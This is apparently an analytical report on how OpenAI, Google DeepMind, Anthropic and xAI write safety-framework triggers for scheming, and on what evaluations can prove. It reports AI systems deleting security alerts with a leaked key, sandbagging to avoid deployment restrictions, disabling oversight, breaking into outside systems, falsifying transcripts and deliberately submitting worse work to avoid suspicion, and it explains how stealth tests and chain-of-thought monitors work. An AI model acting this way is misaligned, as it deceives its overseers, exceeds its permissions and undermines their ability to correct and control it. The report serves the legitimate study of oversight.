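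The wording still supports the Midas Project's reading. The appendix lists lack of autonomy as one way to meet the duty, which would be unnecessary if the duty never applied to models without autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, had already described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Nolan reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also rejected OpenAI's claim that the wording is ambiguous.

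Even on the stricter reading, OpenAI might have satisfied the duty by arguing in a Safeguards Report that the model lacked autonomy. The main difference is that the stricter reading requires OpenAI to make a positive case, state its limitations and persuade the Safety Advisory Group that the remaining risk is small enough, while OpenAI's reading requires no such report until someone finds that the model has autonomy.

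### How a weak proxy can switch off a trigger

OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High cybersecurity capability, so it assumed that it did. It also could not properly measure the model's long-range autonomy, but there it assumed that the model lacked the capability. Because OpenAI reads its framework as requiring misalignment safeguards only when a model has both capabilities, the second assumption meant that those safeguards were not required, despite the caution of the first.

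The problem is general. Suppose a duty applies only if tests find both properties, and consider models that really have both. Then

$$P(\text{duty applies}) \le P(\text{proxy detects autonomy})$$

If the proxy detects only half of the autonomous models, the trigger will miss at least half of the cases it was written for, even if the cybersecurity tests are perfect.

The direct evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. But the model failed every test from Irregular, a security company, that involved attacks requiring planning over many stages. In some of Irregular's other tests, it gave up or asked for hints, although its instructions forbade this.

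One of OpenAI's tests came close to the danger described in the risk column. The model had to get through a simulated network without triggering too many security alerts. It found a key that OpenAI had left in a log by mistake, used it to enter the system that collected the alerts, deleted them and finished the task. Evading the defences was part of the exercise, so this is weak evidence that the model tends to undermine oversight, but the test shows that it could defeat a monitoring system when it found a weakness.

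OpenAI's definitions also complicate its defence. A model can qualify as High in cybersecurity by automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. Long-range autonomy means carrying out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for something like a cyberattack. These abilities are very similar, and OpenAI had said it could not rule out the first. It could reply that a simulated attack is much shorter and simpler than a real campaign, or that the model might be High only because it is good at finding security flaws. But the overlap made it harder to treat a lack of evidence about autonomy as reassuring.

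The model might also influence the proxy by deliberately scoring low on the autonomy tests. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely acted covertly but sometimes sandbagged on subjects such as biology. In some cases its reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding deployment restrictions. Nobody reported that it had sandbagged on the autonomy tests, but under OpenAI's reading, a low score on them was enough for the safeguards not to apply.

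By July OpenAI had found that its pre-deployment tests missed failures in a different model, one trained to work on tasks for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the failures appeared during limited internal use and that the company then suspended access. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed the next day, closely fits the framework's definition of long-range autonomy, though most of the agents involved ran on a research model far newer than GPT-5.3-Codex.

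### What happened to the complaint

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over the complaint is publicly known. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter from attorneys general of several states asking about the July incident and the company's failure to confirm that its test environment was isolated.

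Meanwhile, OpenAI changed which document the law applies to. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. It kept the Preparedness Framework as a statement of its own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires. A company has a reasonable case for separating the two, since it may be more willing to try ambitious internal rules if a badly worded one can't lead to a fine.

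But the new document has no equivalent of the sentence at the centre of the dispute. Its middle tier for cybersecurity describes much the same abilities as the old High threshold but does not specifically require misalignment safeguards. The document covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight. To make the same complaint about a model released today, the Midas Project would have to argue that the Preparedness Framework is still legally binding, or show that OpenAI broke a promise in the new document's vaguer text.

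The new document includes tiers for loss of control. To reach the second of three, a model must again meet two conditions: it performs about as well as a human expert on complex, sustained tasks, and it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and does not specify a response for each. Its general rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

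### Astra and the Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability, the framework's stronger threshold, in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

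OpenAI had already paused some training for a different reason, after the Hugging Face incident. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how it used the time to harden its research systems and extend monitoring. The Preparedness Framework did not clearly require this pause. Its closest provision commits OpenAI to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working. OpenAI therefore stopped training largely by choice when its models misbehaved, unlike when a dangerous capability triggered a written duty.

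It is debatable whether OpenAI fully met that duty. In February it had treated a capability as present when it could not rule it out. By the same approach, the instruction to halt development applied to Astra from 7 August, but some training and testing continued under the new controls. OpenAI can argue that it had specified adequate controls by then and that only work that didn't meet them had to stop. The framework doesn't specify how detailed the Critical standard must be or whether OpenAI has to publish it. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, and on 18 August it was still promising to do so.

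That same day, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the rewrite was under way. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work, its preparedness team, in July, but the company denied it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. By then, OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient for release. Its evidence included a test based on the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. When run without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in that attack, tried to reach forbidden systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned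 that such results do not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model of this class must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally. It also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, which makes monitoring less dependable.

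OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the framework requires safeguards for internal deployment because of Astra's "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". This is consistent with OpenAI's February reading of the framework, but the company now accepted that both conditions were met. Accepting this probably did not change the result, since a Critical rating requires safeguards during development anyway.

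The most useful change for detecting scheming may be a rule that OpenAI introduced alongside the new monitoring. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The threshold for action is therefore based on what a model does, and the default under uncertainty is to stop. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

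In November OpenAI described its safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training now takes place without internet access, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These rules are more specific than anything in the Frontier Governance Framework about a model that evades control. But OpenAI announced them in blog posts, outside that framework, so it is unclear whether California could penalise the company for breaking them.

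## Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's thresholds for models that could undermine oversight

OpenAI lists deception among its research categories, for which it has few firm duties. Google DeepMind and Anthropic cover the problem more fully in their policies, but neither company's main threshold requires anyone to catch a model deceiving people. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model could get around its overseers. Anthropic also started with capability thresholds, but in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. It now relies mainly on published reports on the risk its models pose.

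### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Most of the framework concerns "critical capability levels", meaning abilities that could lead to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Version 2.0, from February 2025, added an exploratory section on deceptive alignment, which means much the same thing as scheming. The section concerned the level of ability at which the risk might begin, rather than signs that a model was scheming.

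The ability in question is "instrumental reasoning", which means working out what steps would serve a goal, including steps such as avoiding a monitor. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, looks for two results of it. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running. Stealth is the ability to circumvent basic oversight. Version 3.0 had two levels, and version 3.1, published in April 2026, changed both:

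| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | It has enough awareness and stealth that, without added safeguards, the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control | It has enough of both that the company cannot detect or rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning |
| Response in version 3.0 | An automated monitor may read the chain of thought in high-stakes internal uses | None yet, only research |
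| Version 3.1 | Becomes a "tracked" level with periodic risk assessments, and safeguards where the company finds the risk unacceptable | Removed |

A model reaches Google DeepMind's first level when the company "cannot rule out" that the model could undermine human control, so doubt is enough to meet the threshold. California's clause requires the deception to demonstrate a higher risk, which makes doubt a reason not to report. Google DeepMind also doesn't have to establish what goals the model has. An honest model reaches the level if it is skilled enough, because any model that did scheme would need the same two abilities.

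In version 3.0, Level 1 covered models whose reasoning the company could still monitor for signs of trouble. Level 2 began when that monitoring stopped working, and the company had no mitigation for that level. Even at Level 1, it said only that it "may" apply the monitor, and it called the whole section "illustrative only".

### Testing for stealth and situational awareness

Google DeepMind measures these abilities with a set of tests that its researchers introduced in 2025. The stealth tests give a model an illicit objective to achieve without raising suspicion. In one, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model works in customer support and can close more tickets by breaking the rules. A separate system makes occasional checks and penalises violations, so a model scores best if it understands how the checks work and breaks the rules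 without being caught. In another test, an assistant has to make its user miss a meeting, then remove the evidence from a log. Early models sometimes deleted the email reminding the user about the meeting, but almost never removed the evidence from the log.

In one situational awareness test, a model receives a task that needs a long answer, but its configuration file allows only short ones. The model isn't told about the limit and can succeed only by noticing the problem and editing its own configuration.

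When the researchers first ran the tests, in May 2025, the most capable models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic solved two of the five stealth challenges and two of the eleven situational awareness challenges. In November, Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of the eleven on situational awareness. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached neither level.

The reasoning behind that conclusion is that a model needs both abilities to do severe harm by scheming: basic situational awareness, and stealth comparable to that of the most skilled people. If $S$ means that the model has enough stealth and $A$ that it has enough awareness, then

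$$P(\text{able to do severe harm by scheming}) \le \min\{P(S),\,P(A)\}$$

so the company only has to rule out one of the two. This is convenient, but it also means that the argument can come to depend on a single ability. That began to happen in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the new model succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no other model had solved consistently. Its results on the others were uneven, and it was no better at stealth than Gemini 3 Pro, so it stayed below the alert threshold, a line that the company sets slightly before the critical level. If awareness keeps improving, low stealth scores will have to carry most of the argument.

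A low evaluation score is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. Google DeepMind ran automated checks for sandbagging on Gemini 3 Pro and had people read some of the transcripts. They found cases where the model showed that it knew it was in an artificial environment, but none where it deliberately underperformed.

### A deceptive model below the threshold

Outside testers also examined how Gemini 3 Pro tended to behave and found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind's experts reviewed the results and accepted that the model might deceive users in rare situations that could arise in real work. But they judged severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth or situational awareness. The company approved the release.

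A trigger based on evidence of scheming might well have applied here. Under a capability threshold, the same evidence changed nothing.

The decision is easier to defend for that model than for the policy as a whole, because tendencies can carry over from one model to the next. Google DeepMind built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, and the newer model's card reports much better situational awareness but includes no new measurement of deception. If a company accepts a bad tendency because the model is weak, it should measure that tendency again in stronger successors.

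The causes of the tendency also matter. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5, and attributed the observed sabotage largely to two causes. The models played along with scenarios they recognised as fictional, sometimes taking the role of a misaligned AI. They also pursued goals so hard that they ignored implied limits, a tendency that seemed to grow with capability. Role-play in a test may be weak evidence of how a model would behave in real work. Excessive pursuit of goals is more worrying, especially after the events of July 2026, and it can occur without a hidden aim.

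### What version 3.1 requires

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) renamed the old Level 1 "Stealth and Situational Awareness" and kept almost the same definition. It also made the level a tracked capability level, a new category for risks of significant but not severe harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, describes tracked levels as a way to start assessing and reducing a risk before it becomes critical.

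The change made the company's commitment on misalignment firmer, but misalignment no longer has a critical level. Once a model reaches the misalignment level, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from sensitive internal work such as automating AI research. If it finds that risk unacceptable without further safeguards, it will add them. Version 3.0 offered only an illustration, not a duty. However, several stronger duties apply only to critical levels. For those, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument that it has made the risk acceptable, and it aims to tell governments about an unmitigated risk to public safety. The only critical levels left in this part of the framework concern AI research. One covers models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and the other covers models that could replace any of Google's teams working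 on AI capabilities.

With Level 2 removed, a model that can evade basic oversight and a model that can plan undetected by a monitor reading its chain of thought now reach the same level. The company can still treat them differently, since its assessment may consider how likely the model is to circumvent the safeguards, but the framework no longer specifies when chain-of-thought monitoring stops being enough.

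Version 3.1 also takes a model's propensities into account. The company may accept a model at the tracked level if safeguards have made the risk acceptable, or if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the propensities that significant harm would require. The tracked level itself depends on what a model can do, which avoids disputes about intent. Accepting a model because of its propensities reopens those disputes for highly capable models, whose intent is hardest to judge, though "very unlikely" is at least a demanding standard.

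None of these measures stops development, since the rule on acceptable risk at this level covers outside releases and high-risk internal uses but not further training. The company must fully assess a model's capabilities before its first outside release, although it may test earlier. Staff could therefore use a model internally for some time before anyone checks its capacity for stealth.

Google DeepMind lists version 3.1 as its newest framework, and the first reports under it differ in form. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May, inferred from Gemini 3.1 Pro's results that the new model was unlikely to reach any critical level. It reported new tests only for cybersecurity and did not mention the tracked level for stealth. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, covers a larger model and is much more extensive.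 It has a section on AI control, the practice of limiting what a model could do even if it were misaligned, and its assessment of weapons risks has a separate part on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

### Anthropic's route from pausing to reporting

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original design matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. This was an if-then commitment of the kind Karnofsky later described.

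In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found several small breaches (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic considered the risk minimal and responded in part by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. The missing techniques are the more interesting failure because they left Anthropic with the same problem as OpenAI's weak proxies for autonomy.

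In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research in two. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. Once a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had mitigated them.

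The condition was an ability that has nothing to do with deception, but meeting it obliged Anthropic to make an argument about deception. Anthropic therefore had to take the possibility of scheming seriously even without evidence that a model was scheming. The reasoning is that a model doing a company's research has many chances to sabotage it, so the company should be prepared to address that risk whether or not anyone suspects the model.

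The threshold became hard to apply within a year. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a sabotage risk report for the model, as it had promised for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI had declared its cybersecurity threshold met when it faced similar doubt. Anthropic maintained that its model was below the threshold, but did much of the work that crossing it would have required. The difference hardly mattered for detecting scheming, because Anthropic wrote the report without declaring the threshold met.

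Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer commits the company to pause when its models become too capable for its safeguards. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider it made the decision because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now opens with recommendations for the industry, followed by the company's own safety goals and its duty to publish risk reports.

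Anthropic's reasoning has some merit. If one careful company stops while less careful ones carry on, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence. Google DeepMind similarly warns in its framework that some safeguards have much less value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. But competitive pressure was foreseeable in 2023, and a commitment to pause is most useful when pausing is hard, so one that lapses for that reason was never much of a constraint.

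Some people had taken Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees explaining that the policy was an explicit commitment, unlike vaguer promises, and that outsiders should hold the company to it. The commenter made an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments had seemed consistent over time. Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that Karnofsky had written a report on if-then commitments.

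In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. That is true of any company.

### How a risk report argues about sabotage

A risk report is an argument, with no single test that a model passes or fails. One example is Anthropic (2025), a pilot report on sabotage. Its main claims include that the model has only weak abilities to deceive people on complex tasks and that it has no consistent dangerous goals. The report also covers monitoring and other safeguards, then goes through specific routes to catastrophe. The first is "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly poor work across a lot of safety research, so that no single failure stands out.

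The claims support each other. If the model can't deceive well, it will struggle to hide its goals from an audit. If it has no dangerous goals, a gap in the monitoring matters less. So one bad result doesn't necessarily overturn the conclusion, but it does make the conclusion depend more on the remaining claims.

The pilot report bases its claim that the model is weak at deception on three sets of tests, which cover covert sabotage, holding back on research tasks, and planning how to subvert controls. If a model did well on them, the report's conclusion would depend on the model's goals and on monitoring. Anthropic concedes that it isn't highly confident these tests drew out the model's full abilities, so poor scores are weaker evidence than they seem.

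The claim about goals rests on an alignment audit, in which investigators look for hidden or harmful aims. Anthropic supports the audit with trials on "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. If auditors missed the bad goals in such a model, a clean audit of the real model would be much weaker evidence. The report also covers whether the model's behaviour stayed the same after release. A model that behaved well in tests but changed once it had real users would be strong evidence against Anthropic's conclusion, and close to direct evidence of scheming.

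For both claims, the pilot report considers whether deception could be distorting the evidence. It is right to do so, but its answer relies partly on the same model's behaviour. The monitoring also needs to be checked against actual events. Anthropic's search missed one of its four cybersecurity incidents for months, which should lower confidence in any report that relies on the company noticing what its models do.

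A risk report can therefore use evidence of scheming that would not count toward Google DeepMind's threshold. If testers found a "substantial propensity" to deceive in a Claude model, Anthropic would have to explain why its claim about goals still held. The drawback is that such a finding can change the report's conclusion without obliging the company to take any particular action, because the policy no longer requires a halt in response.

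Outside review is supposed to compensate for this. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, has been able to request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. In May, Anthropic refined the rules for updating its account of an individual model's risks between regular reports.

### METR's review and the threshold for accelerated research

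In November 2026 METR, an outside reviewer, concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. In a separate assessment published on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

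This is relevant to sabotage even though nobody accused a model of deception. As models do more research, they have more chances to sabotage it, and people can check less of it. A report that understates acceleration is likely to understate those chances too.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold in its policy concerns AI doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, so that two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace would take one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. METR's estimate doesn't directly measure this speed-up, because it covers a narrower set of tasks and starts from a later, probably faster period. But the threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects one. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models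 and its overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed from current models.

A trigger based on expectations lets a company act without waiting for proof, which is a clear advantage when a danger may be hard to control once it arrives. A model also can't hide the company's forecast by underperforming on a test. But outsiders can't easily tell when a company starts to expect something, and Anthropic could probably have defended making its announcement a few months earlier or later. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR about evidence they can't see, though this is still better than having to trust Anthropic alone.

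### What the two designs catch and miss

A trigger based on evidence of scheming can't catch a model that schemes without leaving evidence. Google DeepMind's level can catch such a model, provided the model doesn't also hide its ability in the tests. The level also applies before a model has done anything wrong, when safeguards are easiest to add. Anthropic's acceleration threshold is less closely tied to deception, since it covers a situation where entirely honest models do so much of the research that people lose track of it.

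Google DeepMind's level can miss models that deceive clumsily. It measures stealth against "basic oversight mechanisms", which assumes that those mechanisms work. OpenAI's agents were not especially stealthy, and they got as far as they did partly because nobody acted in time on the evidence available to read. A model could score badly on every stealth test and still do a lot of damage in a company whose monitors are switched off or whose staff ignore the alerts. The tests also give each task to a single model, whereas OpenAI's agents worked together.

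Anthropic's risk reports should be better at catching such cases, because they cover goals and monitoring as well as ability. They are weaker at catching recklessness. By Anthropic's account, the Claude models that broke into real companies had no aims beyond their assigned tasks, so an audit could have correctly found no consistent dangerous goals in any of them. And because the company writes the argument, it can usually find a reason why a worrying result doesn't change the conclusion. An external reviewer can object, but METR did so only months after the August report became public.

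For both companies, evidence of scheming matters mostly after something else has brought a model under scrutiny. For Google DeepMind, that is the model's abilities. Anthropic writes risk reports about its deployed models regardless, so it can consider new evidence sooner, though the consequences are less certain.

### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Of three other large developers, only xAI has clearly used a measured rate of deception as a threshold. When METR compared published policies in December 2025, Meta's covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and Microsoft's covered weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Neither had a category for deception or loss of control. xAI's policy covered loss of control and relied heavily on numerical benchmarks. Its August 2025 version required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK before release. MASK is a benchmark that uses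 prompts to pressure models to contradict what they believe. Loss of control is still one of the two main headings for model behaviour in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). A numerical limit is easy to check and leaves the company little room to argue, but this one is very permissive because it allows lies in almost half of cases. Lying under pressure from a prompt is also different from deceiving a developer to escape control.

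## What tests and monitoring can prove about scheming

xAI's limit on lying treats a test score as a guide to how a model will behave in use. Every trigger based on evidence of scheming makes an assumption like this, and how safe the assumption is depends on where the evidence comes from. Staged tests can establish that a model is able to deceive and sometimes will, but they are a poor guide to how often. Records from real use are a better basis for a duty to report, although they contain only what somebody looked for. Researchers have also begun to look for signs of deception in models' internal activity, which so far can support an investigation but not replace one.

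### Apollo's tests and the comparison with ape language

In 2024 Apollo Research reported that five leading models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were capable of scheming in staged scenarios. In one scenario, the researchers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it to achieve that goal at all costs. The model then found information suggesting that its developers wanted something else, and it had a chance to disable an oversight mechanism. Models sometimes did so. In another scenario, a model learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of a set of questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without that information, and wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to underperform.

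*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes and criticises these experiments. It compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would turn up by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee and counted its signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting it without realising.

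Summerfield and colleagues think studies of scheming are often flawed because they rely on striking anecdotes, leave out control conditions, don't specify what would count as scheming, and describe models as having beliefs and desires that the results don't establish. In one well-known study of sandbagging, for example, the researchers had instructed or trained the models to give wrong answers, so the result is what one would expect from models that follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74 per cent of games, which the critics accept as cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and these may just be bad moves.

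They also argue that the cover story often makes a result sound worse than it is. A model told both to finish a set of problems and to shut down may waver between the two, and a researcher can report that it resisted shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anyone. The blackmail test that California's legislators heard about has a related problem. Anthropic acknowledged that its scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

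Researchers who study scheming argue that a single example is enough if the concern is the worst case. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a repeated pattern can settle which. Their objection holds if the aim is to predict behaviour, but one clear case can still show that a model is able to scheme.

Another answer is that scheming could be catastrophic, so evaluators should accept weaker evidence of it. The critics respond that the stakes shouldn't affect how anyone assesses the evidence. They are right about this too, but a duty to report can still reasonably rest on suspicion, because a mistaken report does little harm.

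Much of the evidence published since July 2025 doesn't depend on contrived scenarios. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment or benchmarks of models' propensity for it, but concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power, so the critics were right to doubt that the staged studies had found models with secret ambitions.

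### Why pleasing a grader can look like scheming

Developers train models partly by using an automated grader to score the models' work. A model may learn to do what its developer wants, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, both kinds of model behave identically.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking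 a promise to a supervisor. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy breaks the promise, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader rewards completion}) - R(\text{grader rewards honesty})$$

A model that cared only about what the leadership wanted would have a negative gap, and one that followed the grader would have a positive gap. The contrast between two authorities matters because when the team had earlier changed models' beliefs about only one, the models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing, so a model serving its users looked the same as one serving its grader.

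The team applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 points. A late version broke it 87 and 9 per cent of the time, a gap of 78 points. Anyone who had tested only the copy of the late version that believed the grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91 per cent of the time, and might reasonably have called it honest. These versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the upward trend appeared on some tasks but not all.

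Summerfield and colleagues had asked for this kind of controlled comparison, and it helps explain why evidence of scheming is so hard to interpret. A model that wants approval will hide its cheating because graders penalise cheating they notice, and a model with a secret long-term aim will hide it because being caught could lead to retraining. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. They cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model got hold of a task's correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Either motive could explain this, and either could also explain why OpenAI's agents falsified transcripts in July for a scorer that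 did not exist.

A rule that applies only to models with a hidden long-term aim would therefore be nearly impossible to enforce on behavioural evidence. A rule about deceiving the developer is more workable, since a model that wants approval and a model protecting another goal can both meet its condition through the same behaviour. The difference between them matters more when the developer decides how to respond. Improving the grader might fix a model that wants approval, although Højmark and colleagues warn that training has nothing to correct if the model is good at predicting its grader. If the model is protecting another goal, a better grader may just teach it to hide more carefully.

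### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness makes scheming harder to measure. Summerfield and colleagues were sceptical of early claims about it. They discuss a study in which researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models answered better than chance, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model could recognise a test in someone else's transcript without realising when it is being tested itself, just as an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

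Newer transcripts come closer to scheming because they show models using a guess about the test to decide what to do. When Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preference openly in the instructions, some models identified it as a trap. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The team chose these transcripts as illustrations, so they don't indicate how often this happens. To avoid such reactions, the team instilled beliefs through training instead of through the instructions.

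The same problem affects attempts to train scheming away. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models against covert action. If a model acts covertly less often after such training, it may have become less inclined to do so, or it may have learned to recognise when it is being checked. Højmark and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, report that the training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. They call this preliminary evidence that the model learned to recognise checks. A developer that wanted to lift a restriction after retraining a model would therefore need more evidence than a lower rate of covert action on the same tests.

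Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse as well as better. When a model plays along with a scenario it recognises as fictional, as some Gemini models did, a bad result may exaggerate how badly it would behave in real work.

### How often a flag is right

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if scheming is rare. Suppose a test catches 80 per cent of the models that scheme and wrongly flags 1 per cent of those that don't. If $b$ is the share of models that scheme, the chance that a flagged model really is scheming is

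$$P(\text{schemes} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.01\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose a test flags 80 per cent of models that scheme and about 1 per cent of those that don't. If 50 of 1,000 models scheme, the test flags 40 of them and about 10 honest models, so about 81 per cent of its flags are correct. If only 5 of the 1,000 scheme, the same test flags 4 of them and still flags about 10 honest models, so about 29 per cent of its flags are correct.

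Evaluation awareness mainly affects how many schemers the test catches. The table shows what happens if that falls from 80 to 20 per cent while false alarms stay at 1 per cent:

| Share of models that scheme | Share of schemers caught | Chance that a flagged model schemes | Chance that a cleared model schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 81% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 29% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 20% | 51% | 4% |
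| 0.5% | 20% | 9% | 0.4% |

The last column is more worrying for a regulator. A clean result on the better test lowers the chance that a model is scheming from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. On the worse test, a clean result lowers it only to about 4 per cent, so a developer that cited it would be offering very little reassurance.

A flag that is right 29 per cent of the time could justify a confidential report, but it would be a weak reason to halt a product. If a second test with the same error rates also flagged the model, and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, the probability that the flag was right would rise to about 97 per cent. Running the same scenario again doesn't achieve that, because whatever caused a false flag the first time will probably cause another.

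Nobody knows these error rates. Researchers can estimate how many schemers a test catches by trying it on models they have trained to misbehave, but a model that developed hidden aims by itself might behave differently. Estimating false alarms requires models known to be honest, and no one can certify that a model is honest. NIST, the US standards agency, faced a simpler version of this problem when it used an automated tool to search AI agents' transcripts for cheating. People checked every case of successful cheating that NIST reported, but NIST warned that the tool might have missed others.

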